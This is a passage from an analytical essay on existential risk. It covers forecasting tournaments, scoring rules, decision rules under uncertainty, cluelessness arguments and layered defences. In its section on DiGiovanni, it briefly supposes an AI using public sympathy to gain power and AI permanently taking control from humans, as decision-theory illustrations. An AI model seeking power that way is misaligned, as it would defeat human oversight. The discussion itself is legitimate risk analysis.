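Some of the gap arises because Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors without a future worth having, and he looks about twenty years further ahead. Ord and the superforecasters rank AI, nuclear war and natural dangers in the same order. Hadshar writes that they also agree about the ratios, but Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters think it is about five times as dangerous. They rank engineered pandemics and nuclear war in opposite orders. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33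 times as dangerous, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely to cause extinction.

Discussion did little to resolve forecasters' disagreement about extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports a median of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters for extinction from any cause, and says that few people changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem recommends. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will ever be able to show that they were wrong. They also found that the participants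 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

The institute followed this up with a longer debate between a smaller group of worried and sceptical forecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but still disagreed. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow the disagreement, but learning the answer to one of the most informative would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

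It is not obvious which group to believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who were good at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts. But that group of experts had only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

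The disagreement extends beyond AI. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risks from advanced biotechnology. The experts' estimate was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times theirs for extinction. Clancy wanted to know whether speeding up science would do more good than harm, and the answer depended partly on which group was right. He leans towards the superforecasters and regards the tournament as the best evidence available.

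The wording of the question may matter even more than the choice of group. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it gave the same people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought wording would sway experts and superforecasters less, which is likely. But even if it affected them a thousand times less, their answers to the two versions would still differ by a factor of several hundred.

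### Checking the forecasters

Three years after the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

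Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

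Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were more accurate overall over the three years, and the participants with the best scores were about as worried about the risk as those with the worst. The results on AI weaken one argument for low estimates, that advanced AI is a long way off. But disagreement about when it will arrive explains only part of the difference between the groups' estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

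Narayanan and Kapoor are much happier with forecasts of milestones like these, because the milestones aren't unique or very rare and we can find out who is good at predicting them. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030.

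The panel has since made forecasts about catastrophes too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For disasters of the same size, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters had given about 2% and its AI experts 12%. The newer figures are in the same range, which is mildly reassuring about the stability of the estimates but doesn't show that they are right.

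Other surveys give very different estimates. At a meeting of leaders in the field in early 2026, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk tiny would have been unlikely to attend. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. "Catastrophic" presumably means something much milder there, because the institute's panel gave AI at most a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 produced a median of 5% for extinction or something similarly severe. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take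 part because he thought many of the questions assumed the point of view of people who fear the worst.

### Could a track record expose a bad forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't find out who exaggerates even if the institute had hundreds of answers instead of 38. They give an example to show why.

Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would we need for a 95% chance that F scores higher?

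The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and there they differ by very little. If we write ε for G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is

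logarithmic score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

Luck affects the scores much more than F's advantage does. For the advantage to exceed the effect of luck, the number of forecasts has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score. A more exact calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G are forecasting different events. Most of the luck then comes from the 99% of questions on which they are equally good. If they forecast the same events, as people in a tournament do, their scores on those questions are identical and cancel out. With the logarithmic score, both the average and the variance of the remaining difference are about ε²/4, so the number of questions needed is roughly

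2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. With the Brier score it is about 80,000. Nobody is going to answer that many questions either, but most of them would be wasted on events that aren't rare. If we asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough.

Larger mistakes are easier to find. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If every estimate were correct, the chance of this would be only about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare events "empirically undetectable". Their argument that a forecaster's skill may not carry over to a very different subject is stronger. An excellent record on elections gives us no reason to believe a forecaster who predicts that aliens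 will land next year. Similarly, an excellent record on a thousand rare events unrelated to AI may give us no reason to trust a forecast about AI.

They also worry that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned a probability of 0 to an event that happens. However, a forecaster who is unsure about a probability gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the possible values. If you think the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, your best report is about 0.5%. This may look alarmist to someone who is fairly sure the lower figure is correct, but it is also the right number for calculating expected value.

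### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is.

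She also argues that a probability can be useful without a clear reference class. The nuclear policy expert James Acton has compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only the results from before 1804. He still thinks such forecasting is worth trying because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the risk.

Her best evidence is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. In mid-December 2021 the forecasters' combined estimate was 34%. It rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can do well on an important question without much of a reference class, although one success doesn't show how often they do. Unlike people forecasting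 extinction, they also had new reports to read every week and learned the answer within months.

Hickman suggests using shorter-term questions to find out who understands AI best. If someone is constantly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should be slower to believe them when they say it is all hype. That is reasonable for claims about the speed of progress, and the superforecasters' poor predictions of AI test results should count against them there. But the institute later found no connection between accuracy and views about long-term risk, which suggests that this method cannot yet tell us much about extinction.

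She gives an example of how numbers help two people understand a disagreement. One puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the other puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if AI helped someone carry out a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 if it did. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

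The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if one happens, already comes to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. Hickman doesn't mention the mistake, but it helps her case, because nobody could have noticed it if the first person had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would be worrying.

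## Ranking dangers without knowing which will happen

A town council that can afford either a flood wall or a second fire engine can choose between them without knowing which disaster will come next. It needs a rough idea of how often the river floods, how often houses burn, and how much damage the wall or the engine would prevent. Rough figures can likewise be enough to rank existential risks.

Suppose researchers have studied three dangers, each of which would end humanity. The most they can say about the chance of each in the next century is:

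- A: 1% to 10%
- B: 0.01% to 0.1%
- C: 0.5% to 5%

Nobody knows which of these will happen, and probably none will. Even if all three risks are at the top of their ranges, the chance of escaping all of them is about 0.9 × 0.999 × 0.95, or 85%, assuming they are independent. Suppose that $10 million would remove a tenth of whichever risk we spent it on. Spending it on A would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, and spending it on B would lower it by 0.001 to 0.01 points. The smallest reduction from A is ten times the largest reduction from B, so A ranks above B wherever in the ranges the true figures lie.

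We can't order A and C this way, because spending on C would lower the chance of extinction by 0.05 to 0.5 points, which overlaps with the range for A. We might still be able to order them if we knew how their chances were related. For example, if both depend on how well governments cooperate, A might be twice as likely as C at every level of cooperation, and then A would come first. A list of separate ranges leaves this out, so it can make dangers look harder to compare than they are.

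A defender of step 2 will say that nobody has good grounds for the ranges. That is a serious objection for AI, given how far apart the forecasters were. But some comparisons can hold even if the estimates are very wrong. Toby Ord's figure for nuclear war is a thousand times his figure for asteroids and comets, and the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is nearly as high as his. Even if both figures for nuclear war were a hundred times too high, nuclear war would still rank above asteroids and comets.

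### What the money achieves

The most likely danger isn't always the best one to spend money on. Suppose nobody knows how to do much about A, and $10 million would remove only a hundred-thousandth of it. Spending the money on A would then lower the chance of extinction by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Spending it on B would lower the chance by at least 0.001 points, even though A is at least ten times as likely as B. With these ranges, A is certain to be the better choice only if the money removes more than a hundredth of A, and B is certain to be better if the money removes less than a ten-thousandth of A. Between those two fractions, either could be better.

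This gives step 3 some support. We usually know even less about what the money would achieve than about the danger itself, because nobody has a record of extinctions that spending prevented.

How much other people already spend also matters. They will probably have paid for the cheapest and most promising projects first, so later money tends to achieve less. Suppose that each doubling of the budget for a danger removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that A already gets $1 billion a year while C gets $10 million. Another $10 million would double C's budget and remove a tenth of its risk, which is 0.05 to 0.5 points. The same amount would raise A's budget by only 1% and remove about 0.15% of its risk, which is 0.0015 to 0.015 points.

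So C now comes ahead of A throughout the ranges, although we have learned nothing new about how likely either is. But if C is at the bottom of its range and A at the top, C stays ahead only until its budget reaches nearly $40 million. Neglect is also only a clue, since people may be ignoring a danger because nobody can do anything about it.

Someone can therefore accept that A is the greatest danger without accepting that the next dollar should go to A, and vice versa.

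### When nothing tells the dangers apart

Suppose we know even less, and nothing we know distinguishes A, B and C. Then step 3 is right that we can't put one first, but it doesn't follow that we should keep the money.

Say we have $30 million. The first $10 million spent on any danger removes 10% of its original risk, the next $10 million removes 5%, and the next 2.5%. With no reason to favour one danger, we could choose one at random and spend everything on it, or we could give each an equal share. If a, b and c are the chances of the three dangers, whatever they are, the average reduction in their sum is

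one danger at random: 17.5% × (a + b + c)/3 ≈ 5.8% × (a + b + c)

equal shares: 10% × (a + b + c)

Equal shares do better for every possible a, b and c. We don't need the principle of indifference to reach this result, because we never assumed that the dangers were equally likely. Equal shares also do better than keeping the money, unless all three chances are zero or we have a better use for it.

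Dividing money equally among dangers is a mistake when a project achieves nothing until it is fully funded, as with a spacecraft built to deflect an asteroid. It would then be better to choose one danger, by lottery if necessary, and fully fund the work on it. The size of an equal share also depends on how we list the dangers, a problem that also affects the principle of indifference. But we rarely have equivalent evidence about every danger. For example, our species' long survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids but not the risk from engineered viruses.

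### Rules for choosing

Some rules for making decisions, unlike expected value, need no probabilities. To compare these rules, suppose we can spend a sum on A, on C, on both equally, or on something unrelated such as schools. The table shows how well things would turn out for humanity, from 0 to 100. For simplicity, we assume that at most one of the dangers happens and that money spent on it would let some people survive.

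| Spend the money on | A happens | C happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 99 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 99 |
| Half on each | 35 | 20 | 99 |
| Schools | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The choice with the highest expected value depends on where the chances fall within their ranges. At the top of both ranges, spending on A has an expected value of about 90.7, and spending on schools 86.5. At the bottom of both, schools have the higher expected value, 98.7 against 98.2 for A. If A has a 1% chance and C a 5% chance, spending on C is narrowly best. So this rule needs probabilities, but they can be vague. Spending on A is best whenever A's chance is above 2%, wherever C is in its range, so we only need to decide whether A's chance is above or below 2%.

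Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Half on each has a worst score of 20 and every other option has a worst score of 10, so we should split the money. This requires no probabilities, but we would have to split it even if C had a one-in-a-billion chance. If we add a column for unforeseen dangers and every option scores 0 there, all four have the same worst outcome and maximin no longer favours any of them.

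In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) discusses a version of maximin for people whose credences are ranges. Under this rule, they choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest, which here means spending on A. Mogensen objects that following this rule means acting as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which rationality may allow but surely doesn't require.

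Under minimax regret, we compare each result with the best we could have done. If we spend on A and C happens, we score 10 when we could have scored 30, so our regret is 20. We then choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 20 for A, 25 for half on each, and 50 for the other two, so A comes first. The column for unforeseen dangers makes no difference, because our regret there is 0 whatever we choose.

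However, adding an option that nobody wants can change the answer. Imagine a crash programme that scores 60 if C happens, 0 if A happens and 99 if neither does. Once it is available, the largest regret rises to 50 for spending on A and to 40 for spending half on each, so we should now split the money. It seems odd that the crash programme should affect the choice between the other options, since its own largest regret is 60, the worst of all.

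Neither of the rules that do without probabilities recommends schools. If the probabilities are missing, inaction doesn't win by default.

The best rule for a defender of step 3 is the maximality rule, which Mogensen thinks is too plausible to dismiss. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability we consider reasonable. No option in the table meets that condition against any other, so all four are permissible. This would change if new evidence narrowed the range for A to between 3% and 10%, because spending on A would then beat the other three.

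### When the side effects are unknown

The examples so far assume that spending money on a danger always reduces it. Suppose instead that spending on A might cut the risk from A by a tenth or, by making people complacent, raise it by a tenth. The chance of extinction could then fall or rise by as much as one percentage point. Under the maximality rule, we couldn't say that spending on A was better than doing nothing, even if we were certain that A was the greatest danger. This is the strongest form of step 3, and it has little to do with not knowing which danger will happen.

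Efforts to reduce risk may already have backfired. The philosopher David Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in the episode *#18 David Thorstad* of their podcast, that lobbying about extinction from AI had produced a backlash against all AI regulation. He thought this helped leave more immediate problems, such as fraud and deepfake pornography, without the rules they needed. It is hard to know what would have happened without the lobbying.

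Hilary Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* (2016) how far side effects can reach. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her, yourself and perhaps a few drivers. The delays spread, and sooner or later a couple conceive a different child, because a few seconds can change which sperm reaches the egg. Everything that child and their descendants do is partly a result of your stopping.

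These effects grow over time, although some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If you step forward when a coin lands heads and back when it lands tails, you will end up, on average, about 8 steps from where you started after 100 tosses and about 80 steps away after 10,000. The unforeseeable effects of stopping will almost certainly matter more than the help you gave, for better or worse.

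Greaves doesn't conclude that you should leave the old lady where she is. You have no more reason to think that stopping will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that walking on will. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value, although the actual effects won't. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you do have reasons to expect particular effects in each direction, but you can't tell how to weigh them. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

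Mogensen discusses one of her complex cases, distributing bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might produce more inventions, more environmental damage, or both. These effects could slightly change the chance of human extinction, but nobody knows in which direction.

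Such a small change can matter a great deal if we count future people. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that at least 10^16 people could live in the future. Mogensen gives a figure of about $4,500 for saving a young child through the Against Malaria Foundation. If that donation also raised or lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10^15, the expected effect would be ten lives lost or gained, compared with the one life saved. So Mogensen argues that, under the maximality rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the foundation to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish.

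He expects the same problem with projects that aim to prevent extinction, because nobody can observe whether they work. But he admits that he can't prove our credences must be so wide, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct. He can't find a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating our uncertainty.

Anyone who uses this argument to deny that we can rank AI or pandemics above other dangers must also accept that we can't say malaria nets do more good overall than giving someone a day dressed up as a superhero.

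### DiGiovanni on unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to effects that nobody has thought of. He uses "impartial altruist" to mean someone who gives weight to all the consequences of an action, however distant, and argues that such a person has no reason to choose any option over any other.

Part of the difficulty is the catch-all, the set of considerations nobody has thought of yet. In DiGiovanni's example, a well-meant campaign for the welfare of digital minds creates sympathy that a dangerous AI could use to gain power. Once we have discovered one drawback like this, we don't know how many more to expect. The considerations we know about are also a biased sample, because people who want to act are more likely to think of reasons for acting, and people notice ideas that interest them or that their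 friends discuss.

Even the possibilities we have thought of are vague. "AI takes over" includes futures in which humans get nothing and futures in which they keep 1% of everything within reach. We can divide these further, but DiGiovanni thinks we will run out of time and imagination long before we know how good or bad each one is.

He applies this to research on controlling AI systems that might try to cause harm. He supposes that the research could lower the chance of AI permanently taking power from humans by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 point because companies might become complacent. It could also affect other dangers, such as a war between great powers. He is unsure whether a future in which humans spread through space would be better overall than one in which AI did.

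DiGiovanni says that he pulled his numbers "out of thin air" to make the point that nobody has a reason to prefer narrower ranges. But arbitrary numbers can't show that this research might do more harm than good. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who think that on any reasonable credence, efforts to reduce AI risk do better than saving one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily the efforts could backfire.

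In a summary also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers many objections. Perhaps the most natural is that unknown effects cancel out, as they do for Greaves's old lady. He replies that they stop cancelling out as soon as we discover a new effect, because the discovery should change what we expect from those still undiscovered. This is true, but if a discovery led us to expect more drawbacks, we would have a reason to lower our estimate. The discovery would make the options incomparable only if we couldn't say even roughly how far to lower it.

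Another objection is that everyday decisions have unknown effects too, and we still manage to make them. DiGiovanni agrees, but says we understand everyday situations better. Filling in the missing details differently seldom changes which flat or job we should choose, but he thinks it often changes what we should do to improve the whole future. He points out that people who try to improve it have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

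By that standard, many decisions about existential risk look more like everyday ones. A government that pays for an asteroid survey mostly wants to protect its own citizens and their grandchildren. The survey doesn't make an impact more likely, although technology for deflecting asteroids could be misused. The government can fund the survey without an opinion on who should settle the galaxy. DiGiovanni says that his argument applies only to impartial altruism and other values concerned with very distant consequences. People can still act on compassion or honesty, for example.

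### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, saw promise in several but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the largest prize of up to $50,000.

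Elliott Thornley argues that we can rule out some options even when we are clueless. Suppose that exactly one of two dangers is real and we have no idea which. Preparing for the real one would save 100 lives, preparing for the other would save none, and a third option would save one life for certain. The maximality rule allows us to choose the third option, because each of the other two might have only a tiny chance of helping. But if we toss a fair coin to decide which danger to prepare for, we can expect to save 50 lives whatever the probabilities are, so we shouldn't settle for saving one.

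More generally, Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. One of the judges replied that this is a very weak reason to choose it, since the same option might be terrible on another set. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set, while leaving and campaigning for a pause might be best on another.

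Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the maximality rule gives a single outlier too much power. If 999 reasonable sets of probabilities favour A and one favours C, it treats A and C as incomparable. Vinding suggested that one option can be better than another to a degree, and one of the formulas in the essay divides the distance between the middles of two ranges by the sum of half their widths. For the original example, in which $10 million removes a tenth of any danger, this gives

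A over C: (0.55 − 0.275) / (0.45 + 0.225) ≈ 0.41

A over B: (0.55 − 0.0055) / (0.45 + 0.0045) ≈ 1.2

A result above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap. A is therefore clearly better than B and moderately better than C, which seems more useful than no ranking at all. But the middle of a range depends on its ends, which are often arbitrary. If we raised the upper limit for C from 5% to 12%, C would rank slightly ahead. For this reason, one of the judges doubted that the method would help much in practice.

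The other second-place essay defended a form of "bracketing", which means basing a decision only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. DiGiovanni says people who accept bracketing should arguably work on nearer-term problems. This needn't change much for existential risks, because a disaster that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive at the time.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

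Huge numbers of possible future lives make dangers hard to rank even when we know the side effects. If Bostrom is right about how many people could live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. The worry is that tiny probabilities of vast losses would then dominate every choice. Pierson and Gibert explain that philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it requires us to accept any finite loss for a minute chance of an infinite gain.

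This affects the ranking of dangers less than it seems to. A, B and C would each end humanity, so each puts roughly the same number of lives at stake. Their order is the same whether we multiply each reduction in risk by 10^16 future lives or by the eight billion people alive now.

Problems arise when the stakes differ. Suppose someone claims that a physics experiment could destroy every inhabited planet in the galaxy, a loss a million times as great as human extinction. A one-in-ten-million chance of that would count as much as a 10% chance of A. If we replied that the chance was much lower, they could describe an even greater loss. Unless we gave some disasters a probability of exactly zero, whoever imagined the largest one would decide our priorities.

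If we ignored every probability below some limit, such as 1 in 100,000, we would ignore any number of very unlikely dangers, even if together they added up to a serious risk. The limit also causes problems for people who act together. If 100,000 people each give $100 to a $10 million programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each of them lowers it by about one in 100 million, and if they all ignored effects that small, nobody would pay for the programme.

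Alternatively, we could limit how bad we count any outcome as being. This stops people from winning the argument by describing ever greater disasters, but it also means that once a loss is large enough, we should care very little whether it becomes a thousand times larger. A third answer is to treat more extreme claims as less likely. That is sensible, but the probability has to fall faster than the claimed loss grows, and it is hard to show that it does.

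The case for reducing existential risk doesn't have to depend on such numbers. If the chance of A is only 1% and $10 million reduces it by a tenth, the money saves an expected eight million people alive today. That is $1.25 per life, compared with about $4,500 for bed nets. If the same money reduces the chance of A by only a hundred-thousandth, the cost per life is $12,500 if that chance is 1% and $1,250 if it is at the top of the range, so it is unclear whether the money would do more good spent on A or on bed nets.

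## Protecting against dangers in general

If we can't tell whether another $10 million would do much about a particular danger, it might be better to spend it on something that would help no matter what happens. This is the most constructive conclusion drawn from the argument. It seems to offer protection without requiring us to identify the danger, and therefore without the estimates that are unjustified according to step 2.

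### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended a version of this idea, mostly about industrial hazards. *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means foreseeing a harm and preventing it. To do this well, we need to know how bad the harm would be, how probable it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. The Wildavskys think it is often impossible to know all this. Resilience means recovering from harm after it happens and learning from it. This requires resources with many uses, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as much as removing every hazard from the workplace.

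Wildavsky did not think resilience was enough on its own. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he says we need a balance, because leaving everything to resilience would overload our ability to respond. He wanted the United States to develop several energy sources so that it could cope if one failed. He also wanted to guard in advance against "the most likely or most dangerous" harms. But nobody can pick those out without ranking the dangers, so his own strategy needs the kind of comparison that step 3 rules out.

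Wildavsky's case for resilience is also weaker for extinction than for industrial accidents. It relies on trial and error, in which early machines fail, people find out why, and later machines are safer, but extinction can happen only once. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles smaller disasters well will have more resources and better coordination when something worse happens. This is plausible for pandemics, which range from small to large, but less so for a danger that has no small version.

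### Deutsch and the urn

Among general resources, Deutsch cares most about fundamental knowledge. He told Walker that it protects against unknown dangers better than research with a specific purpose does. For example, the biologists who discovered messenger RNA in 1961 were not preparing for COVID-19, but their work helped others make vaccines against it within a year.

Nick Bostrom has a darker picture of discovery, in which inventions are balls drawn from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. If we keep drawing, we will eventually get a black one. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes one of his proposed remedies as watching everyone all the time, possibly by making them wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones.

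Deutsch thinks this would probably lead to totalitarianism. He also thinks the picture is wrong, because every white ball we draw reduces the number of black ones. Whether an invention is deadly depends on what else people know. A new virus might destroy a civilisation that needs ten years to make a vaccine but do much less harm to one that needs ten weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that every draw has a 1% chance of being black. Our chance of surviving 100 draws is then about 37%, and our chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If instead each white ball lowers the chance for the next draw by a fiftieth, from 1% to 0.98%, then to 0.96%, and so on, the chance that we never draw a black ball, however long we continue, is about 61%.

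So disaster need not be inevitable, but white balls can also turn other balls black. Machines that make DNA cheaply are useful in medicine, but they also make it easier to build a virus from a published genetic sequence. If each white ball made a black ball a fiftieth more likely on the next draw, instead of less likely, we would have about a 4% chance of surviving 100 draws.

To show that the protective effect is larger, Deutsch points out that a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation could have saved many past civilisations, and that too much science has never destroyed one. However, no civilisation before the 1940s had enough science to destroy itself, so this record is weak evidence about ours. He also says that many more people can work on countermeasures than on weapons, but that doesn't guarantee success. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nobody has a reliable defence against a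 large nuclear attack.

Deutsch concludes that we should draw balls faster. In the example with the 61% chance, drawing twice as fast would only bring the same balls sooner. Drawing faster helps if other dangers threaten us while we wait, but hurts if people need time between inventions to build defences. Asteroids and volcanoes are a poor reason to hurry, since our species' long survival suggests that all natural dangers together have less than about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in a century. Nuclear war is a better reason, if faster research would make it less likely or less deadly.

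Cremer and Kemp see no reason we couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. They want researchers to take bans more seriously. But they doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will be risky, and that would also make it harder to draft a ban.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which they define more narrowly than Wildavsky does, stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

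One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. At the prevention layer, governments can restrict access to dangerous information and try to stop people from joining such groups. If the group releases the virus anyway, health workers still have time to respond, because the virus has to spread from person to person. If cases double every three days, starting ten days earlier means facing about a tenth as many cases. A virus with a long incubation period is more dangerous partly because some of this time passes before anyone notices the outbreak. If the response fails too, the virus would still have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a shelter to kill everyone, and the survivors may be able to rebuild.

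The virus causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 1%. Then p is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

Halving any of the three numbers halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which layer's probability we can halve most cheaply. Cutting e from 1% to 0.5% halves the risk of extinction, while cutting c by the same half a percentage point, from 20% to 19.5%, reduces it by only a fortieth. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% because the damage is global almost at once, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on the layer in between.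 If the budget is large enough and no layer is hopeless, some money should usually go to all three, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

### When one cause defeats several layers

The multiplication is correct only if g and e are the probabilities for cases in which the earlier layers have failed. People who estimate each layer separately can easily miss this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a world war. A war would make it more likely that somebody releases a virus, and it would also make it harder for governments to cooperate against the virus and for survivors to find food. The invented figures below have the same averages as before.

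| | No world war (90%) | World war (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus causes a catastrophe | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Catastrophe becomes global | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Global catastrophe causes extinction | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| All three | 0.004% | 2% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.02% again. The true risk is 0.2%, ten times as high, and about 98% of it comes from the futures with a world war. The formula gives the right answer if we average g over only the futures with a catastrophe, and e over only those where the catastrophe becomes global. Because a catastrophe is more likely during a war, g is then about 21% and e about 4.7%, and multiplying these by 20% gives 0.2%.

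Halving the chance of war in this example would nearly halve the risk of extinction from the virus, although few people would list peace talks as a measure against pandemics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such underlying causes risk factors. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes to this one, and the congestion prevented pilots from using the separate taxiing route that normally kept planes apart.

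### Weaknesses instead of threats

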